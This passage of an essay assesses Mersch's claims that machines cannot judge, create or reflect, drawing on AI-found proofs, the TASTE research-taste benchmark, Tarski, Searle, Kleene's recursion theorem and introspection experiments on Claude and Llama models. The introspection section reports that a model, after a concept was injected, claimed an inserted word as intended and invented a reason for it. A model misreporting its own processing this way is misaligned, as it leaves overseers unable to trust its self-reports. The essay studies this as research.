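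The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. In *The Mathocalypse*, her husband Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes her first reactions to a new one. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a redundant way of writing down a solution, so that a checker can test it by reading only a few symbols. This one was neither of the two standard codes she named, and she called it "alien craziness". She also found the paper's citations often irrelevant and its writing so bad that she needed an AI system to read it. The proof has a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, but Aaronson reported that almost no human yet understood any of the new proofs.

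This bears on the claim that every proof needs imagination. If the claim is true, the imagination came either from the machine or from elsewhere. Mersch could credit Khot, who asked the question, and the mathematicians whose work went into the training data. That is a fair answer for the question but a much less convincing one for the construction, which surprised a specialist who knew that work. The code is also hard to dismiss as the kind of random variation Mersch finds in computer art, because a random construction would not have produced a proof.

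The proof does not refute what Mersch says about judging. Mathematicians had decided long before that the conjecture mattered, and Lean tests a proof by rules given in advance, which is determining judgment in Kant's terms. The same is true of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge proved with Anthropic models in November. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the Lean version at 17.4 million lines. A system searching for such a proof cannot try every approach, so it has to favour some over others. But judging whether an approach is promising as a step towards a fixed goal is narrower than judging whether an idea is worth pursuing at all.

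A month before the OpenAI release, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, including Terence Tao, had argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that the point of mathematics is conceptual understanding rather than proofs. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for that understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign of new insight, which mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until students could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that a flood of machine results will break this link between solutions and understanding.

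Their statement is a mathematical counterpart to the premise that creativity is more than producing something new. It does not support the claim that machines cannot judge, because the medallists are concerned with what mathematics is for and who carries it on. In one of the *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but adds that what counts as understanding has changed before, for instance when mathematicians accepted computer-assisted proofs. If so, no fixed rule defines mathematical understanding, which fits Mersch's view of judgment. Mathematicians may then eventually assess machine proofs by different standards from today's.

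### Testing machine judgment

The closest thing to a direct test of Mersch's conclusion is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which measured how well AI models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers prefer. Baig and colleagues had a Claude model write 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers per question. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence about both.

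| | Agreement with the preferred choice |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Best model (Claude Fable 5) | 60% |
| Other researchers (estimate) | 77% |

With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% nineteen times out of twenty, so even the best model was barely above chance, and the others were not distinguishable from it. Some errors had nothing to do with the quality of the proposals. Swapping their order changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, although they were instructed not to. When the question was hidden, they scored 17 percentage points higher on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues showed the models examples of earlier preferences, the models often just checked which techniques a particular researcher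 liked, which Mersch would recognise as predicting a verdict without judging the work.

The human results also bear on the premise that judgment has no rule. The researchers had written scoring instructions, but before discussion they agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Among those who were strongly confident after discussion, agreement rose to 68%. This looks much like Kant's reflective judgment, in which people cannot prove their verdicts but can still persuade each other. The disagreement also makes the test less conclusive, because the correct answer is what one confident researcher thought. A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that the best model used little text for reasoning and could not search the web.

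Other tests suggest that models are weakest at choosing what to work on. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) covers more than 90,000 proposals that six models wrote from the literature up to 2025. Experts compared some of these proposals with papers that researchers published in 2026, without knowing which texts were written by AI. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, so the most unusual ideas in this sample were mostly not good ideas that researchers had missed.

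These results fit Mersch's expectation that machines produce novelty more easily than they evaluate it, but they cannot prove his claim that machine judgment is impossible. Fable 5 scored 48% when it reasoned briefly and 60% when it reasoned at length, so at least one model's score depended on how much computation it used. Hall and Myers also mention analyses in which AI already exceeds an expert baseline in "experimental research taste". If a later model reached 77%, Mersch could still deny that it judged anything, but he would have to explain what the researchers did that the model did not.

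## Meaning, reflexivity and the response to the essay

Mersch ends the 2019 essay by comparing formal languages with human thought. A formal language must be kept separate from the language used to discuss its truth. Human thought moves freely between the two levels, and Mersch concludes that it has structures of meaning that no manipulation of symbols can simulate.

### Object language and metalanguage

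The sentence "This sentence is false" is false if it is true and true if it is false. In the 1930s the Polish logician Alfred Tarski traced this puzzle, the liar paradox, to languages that can discuss the truth of their own sentences. He required any definition of truth to yield every statement of the form "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white". For the liar sentence, this form gives a contradiction.

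Tarski's solution was to use two languages. The object language has sentences about numbers, for instance, but no word for their truth. The metalanguage has names for those sentences and the word "true". To discuss the truth of the metalanguage's own sentences, one needs a third language, and so on.

The language of arithmetic has no formula True(n) that holds for exactly the code numbers of true arithmetical sentences. If it had one, one could use Gödel's coding to build a sentence L that amounts to "True does not hold for the code number of L", and L would then be true exactly if it were not true. Gödel's own sentence G avoids this contradiction because it concerns proof in a given system, which the language of arithmetic can express.

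People routinely mix the levels without confusion. For example, "'Short' is a short word" mentions the word "short" and then uses it. In *Digital Lifes*, Mersch grants that mathematicians can define a semantics by adding functions that fix what each sign refers to, as Tarski did. But he calls the result at best a "second-order syntax", because real semantics presupposes an irreducible notion of sense.

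He is partly right. Tarski's functions link signs to objects, so "0" stands for the number zero rather than for another sign, and "syntax" is the wrong word for that. But the definition helps only someone who already understands the metalanguage, and a computer that stores it has only stored more signs.

The separation of levels still doesn't show that human thought is beyond simulation. People who move freely between levels run into the liar paradox too. Some formal languages also contain their own word for truth. Saul Kripke constructed one in 1975 by applying "true" in stages. "Snow is white" is settled first, then "'Snow is white' is true", and so on. The liar sentence is never settled, so it has no truth value and causes no contradiction. Mersch could answer that Kripke needs a metalanguage to say that the liar sentence is not true.

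Tarski's theorem limits what a formal language can define, not which sentences a machine can produce. A program running on fixed rules can write "'Short' is a short word" and answer questions about it. The theorem has no bearing on whether the program understands the sentence.

### The critics Mersch draws on

Mersch draws on other philosophers to support the claim about understanding. John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions correctly by following a rule book, and concluded that someone can handle symbols correctly without understanding them. Hubert Dreyfus argued that people think with their whole bodies. Hilary Putnam imagined brains kept alive in vats, and Mersch takes from him the idea that an isolated brain could not judge what its own words refer to. Robert Brandom holds that meaningful action requires a grasp of practical consequences. Since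 these vary with context, the agent has to tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, which Mersch thinks no formal derivation can do.

Mersch changes Putnam's point. Putnam argued that a brain that had always been in a vat could not mean real vats by the word "vat", so its thought "I am a brain in a vat" would be false. He used this to show that we are not such brains. Mersch instead reports the argument as showing that the brain could never find out where it is.

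In the creativity article, Mersch finds one idea behind all these criticisms, that meaning cannot be derived from formal rules. But the critics disagree about what a machine lacks. Searle considered a robot with a camera and arms and thought it would understand no more than the person with the rule book. Dreyfus's and Putnam's arguments depend on the machine lacking a body or contact with the world. A capable robot would have some of both, which would weaken their case but not Searle's.

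The usual reply to Searle's case is that the person is only one part of the system, as a nerve cell is one part of a brain, and that the whole system may understand Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rule book and still not understand a word. His critics reply that the memorised rules might amount to a second system, whose understanding the person does not share. The two sides have no agreed test for understanding that would settle this.

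Mersch considers these criticisms correct but says they do not address the mathematical foundations of computing. Yet he needs them here because the mathematics doesn't establish anything about meaning.

### Recursion and reflexivity

Mersch himself says in *(Un)creative Artificial Intelligence* that machines lack reflexivity, although computation has recursion. The running total in the grading example is recursive because each step builds on the one before.

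DeepDream, a program that the Google engineer Alexander Mordvintsev presented in 2015, applies recursion to pictures. It uses a network trained to recognise objects and keeps the network's connections fixed. The program alters a picture to strengthen whatever the network faintly detects in it, then repeats this with the altered picture. After many rounds, dogs' faces could appear in a cloud. Mersch calls the results "psychedelic kitsch". Each picture feeds into the next step, but no step checks whether looking for dogs is a good way to make a picture.

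According to Mersch, reflexive thinking has three objects: what one is thinking about, the act of thinking, and the manner of thinking, which includes its method and medium. For example, an examiner thinks about a pupil's essay. She also notices that she is grading, that this is her thirtieth essay of the evening, and that she has become impatient. Then she wonders whether marks from 0 to 5 suit such an unusual essay, and she may abandon the scheme.

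Mersch adds, without proving it, that thinking constantly shifts between these levels and mixes them, and that algorithms cannot reproduce this. In *Digital Lifes* he contrasts the closed routines of algorithms with the open-endedness of artistic work, but without an independent test for what counts as "closed", the contrast only repeats the claim.

### The reply from Cologne

The commentary by Trogemann, Heck and Kuhn is the fullest reply to Mersch. It discusses *(Un)creative Artificial Intelligence* rather than the 2019 essay, but the two texts share an appeal to Gödel and Turing and an argument about creativity.

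Trogemann and colleagues agree with Mersch that the AI of their time is not creative, does not think in the usual sense, and has neither consciousness nor semantics. They have few objections to what he says about DeepDream and *Edmond de Belamy*, and they also reject talk of a coming "singularity". They write that they wish the general limits of algorithms were as easy to determine as he suggests. But they find his view of algorithms and art too narrow, and say that he "throws the baby out with the bath water".

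Trogemann and colleagues object that proofs about all cases reveal little about a single learning program. They also argue that completeness and consistency are no more central to most algorithms than to most thinking, and complain that Mersch ignores research on robots and on the role of the body and environment in cognition. In their view, only someone who starts from the theory of computation, which never included an outside world, would think that AI is about artificial brains in a vat.

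This objection counts against Mersch's use of Dreyfus and Putnam, since a program can have sensors and a history of interaction. Trogemann (2025) added that an algorithm need not end with a result, although textbooks often say it must. A web server, for instance, answers requests until somebody switches it off. But a long-running program connected to the world still cannot solve the halting problem, and Searle would deny that the connection gives it understanding.

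Trogemann and colleagues also object that Mersch overlooks what artists do with algorithms. For *Jungle Memory*, Andreas Greiner trained a network on thousands of his own forest photographs to generate new woodland scenes. As he worked, he became concerned about the project's electricity use, which in a few weeks nearly matched what one person in Germany uses in a year. Greiner and Paul Rohlfs then planted a young hornbeam in a museum garden. The tree will need about 80 years to absorb the carbon dioxide released in making the pictures.

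Although an algorithm made the pictures in *Jungle Memory*, the work examines its own means, as Mersch demands of art. This makes it a good counterexample to his dismissal of computer art, but not to his claim that machines cannot reflect, because Greiner, not the network, did the reflecting. Trogemann and colleagues agree with Mersch about machines and see no reason to leave the evaluation to them.

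In *Kann KI Kunst?* ("Can AI Make Art?"), Mersch (2025) still describes such pictures as made without a human author, apart from the data and some choice among the results. One of his examples is *Théâtre D'Opéra Spatial*, which won Jason Allen a prize in Colorado in 2022. Allen told the US Copyright Office that he had entered prompts and revisions at least 624 times to reach the first version, which is much more than choosing among results.

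Trogemann and colleagues' most direct challenge to Mersch is that algorithms have to be reflexive to work at all. A program's next step depends on results it has already computed, computers spend much of their time on calculations about themselves, and some programming languages let a program inspect its own parts. They admit that this differs from human reflection, but insist that "reflection" is still the right word.

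Their mathematical example is weak. They say that self-reference distinguishes the more powerful μ-recursion from primitive recursion, but both compute new results from earlier ones. Primitive recursion fixes the number of rounds before it starts, as in "add the next mark, three times". The μ-operator searches for the smallest number that meets a condition. This search may never end if no such number exists, but it need not involve self-reference.

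### A program that uses its own source code

A better example is the recursion theorem that Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. Let f be any procedure that a computer can carry out on a program text and an input. Kleene showed that some program e does to every input x what f does to e's own text and x:

e(x) = f(e, x)

To construct e, let s(p, q) be the text of a program that runs p with the text q built in as its first input. A computer can write this text. Write a program d that takes a text q and an input x and computes f(s(q, q), x). Let e be s(d, d). Running e on x means running d on its own text and x, which gives f(s(d, d), x). Since s(d, d) is e, this is f(e, x).

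Suppose f counts the characters in a text and checks whether there are more than x. Then e reports whether its own text has more than x characters, without being given its length or opening the file where it is stored.

This program meets Mersch's first condition, at least in the thin sense that its own text is the object of its calculation. It does not meet the second, because the text is the same whether the program is running for the first or thousandth time or not at all, and so contains no information about the present act. A programmer can add that information with a log or a step counter. Mersch would still deny that a program with a log is thinking about its act, but he would need a reason other than a lack of self-reference.

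The third condition is the hardest to judge. The text of e describes its method completely, which is more than people know about their own thinking. A program can also use such a description to improve its method without revising its standards. An optimising compiler written in the language it translates can produce a faster version of itself, but its programmers chose speed as the goal. A grading program could likewise revise its weights to match examiners' marks more closely, but that would not address whether essays should get marks.

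Mersch could correctly say that any self-revising program follows a fixed rule for revision, since the program and the machine that runs it together behave like one unchanging program. But if brains obey fixed physical laws, a similar description applies to a person who changes her mind. A fixed lowest level therefore cannot by itself rule out reflexivity, unless Mersch can show that human thought has no such level.

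Kleene's theorem does not remove the limit Turing proved, the unsolvability of the halting problem, because the proof involves running a program on its own text. Trogemann and colleagues are therefore right that algorithms can refer to themselves, and Mersch can accept this without giving up that limit.

### Introspection in language models

A language model does not normally receive a description of its own network, so it has to get information about its internal states in some other way. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested in 2025 whether Claude models can do this. He recorded the activity that a word such as "bread" produces in the network and subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern for the concept. He told the model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activity in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

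To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought and then name the concept. The report had to come before the model had written the word, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own output. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best setting, and almost never reported a thought when none was injected. The model missed injections that were too weak, and its responses became confused when they were too strong.

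Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to what Mersch calls the act of thinking. Lindsey inserted an unrelated word into the model's answer and asked the model whether it had meant to write that word. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also injected the matching concept into the model's earlier activity, it more often accepted the word as its own and invented a reason for it. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as the visible text.

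Ely Hahami and two colleagues repeated the injection test later in 2025 with Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. It also named the concept in 20% of trials, but its performance collapsed when they reworded the question or offered several answers to choose from. When asked to sort injections into four levels of strength, it was right up to 70% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In a 2026 follow-up, Uzay Macar, Lindsey and others traced how open models detect injections. Some parts of the network respond to the injection and suppress other parts that would otherwise produce the answer "no".

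These results are some evidence that a model can register a state of its own processing, which comes closer to meeting the second condition than Kleene's program does. Unlike a thermostat, which also registers a state, the model could sometimes name what caused the state and use that information to answer a different question. The low rates do not rule this out, because people also misreport their mental states. None of the experiments tested the third condition, because none required the models to criticise their way of thinking and replace it.

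### Later uses of Mersch's work

Few responses to the 2019 essay are known. The Cologne commentary is the only detailed reply to this group of texts, and the other documented uses are brief citations on particular points.

One writer on Kant's practical philosophy quotes page 853 of the essay to distinguish algorithmic rationality from human reason. On this account, AI carries out only what Kant called imperatives of skill, which tell someone how to reach a given end, while reason in the full sense must also judge the end. In Kant's example, a doctor needs such instructions to cure a patient and a poisoner needs them to kill someone, and both sets of instructions are equally good if they work. This argument moves Mersch's distinction from knowledge to ethics, where it does not depend on the results of Gödel or Turing.

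The Spanish philosopher Daniel Innerarity cites Mersch's 2020 text in discussing whether machines can be creative. A German-language discussion of AI and art cites the creativity article as an example of a tradition, dating back to the age of Goethe, of valuing individuality and despising the mechanical. This claim concerns the origin of Mersch's view, and by his own distinction between origin and validity, it does not count against the view.
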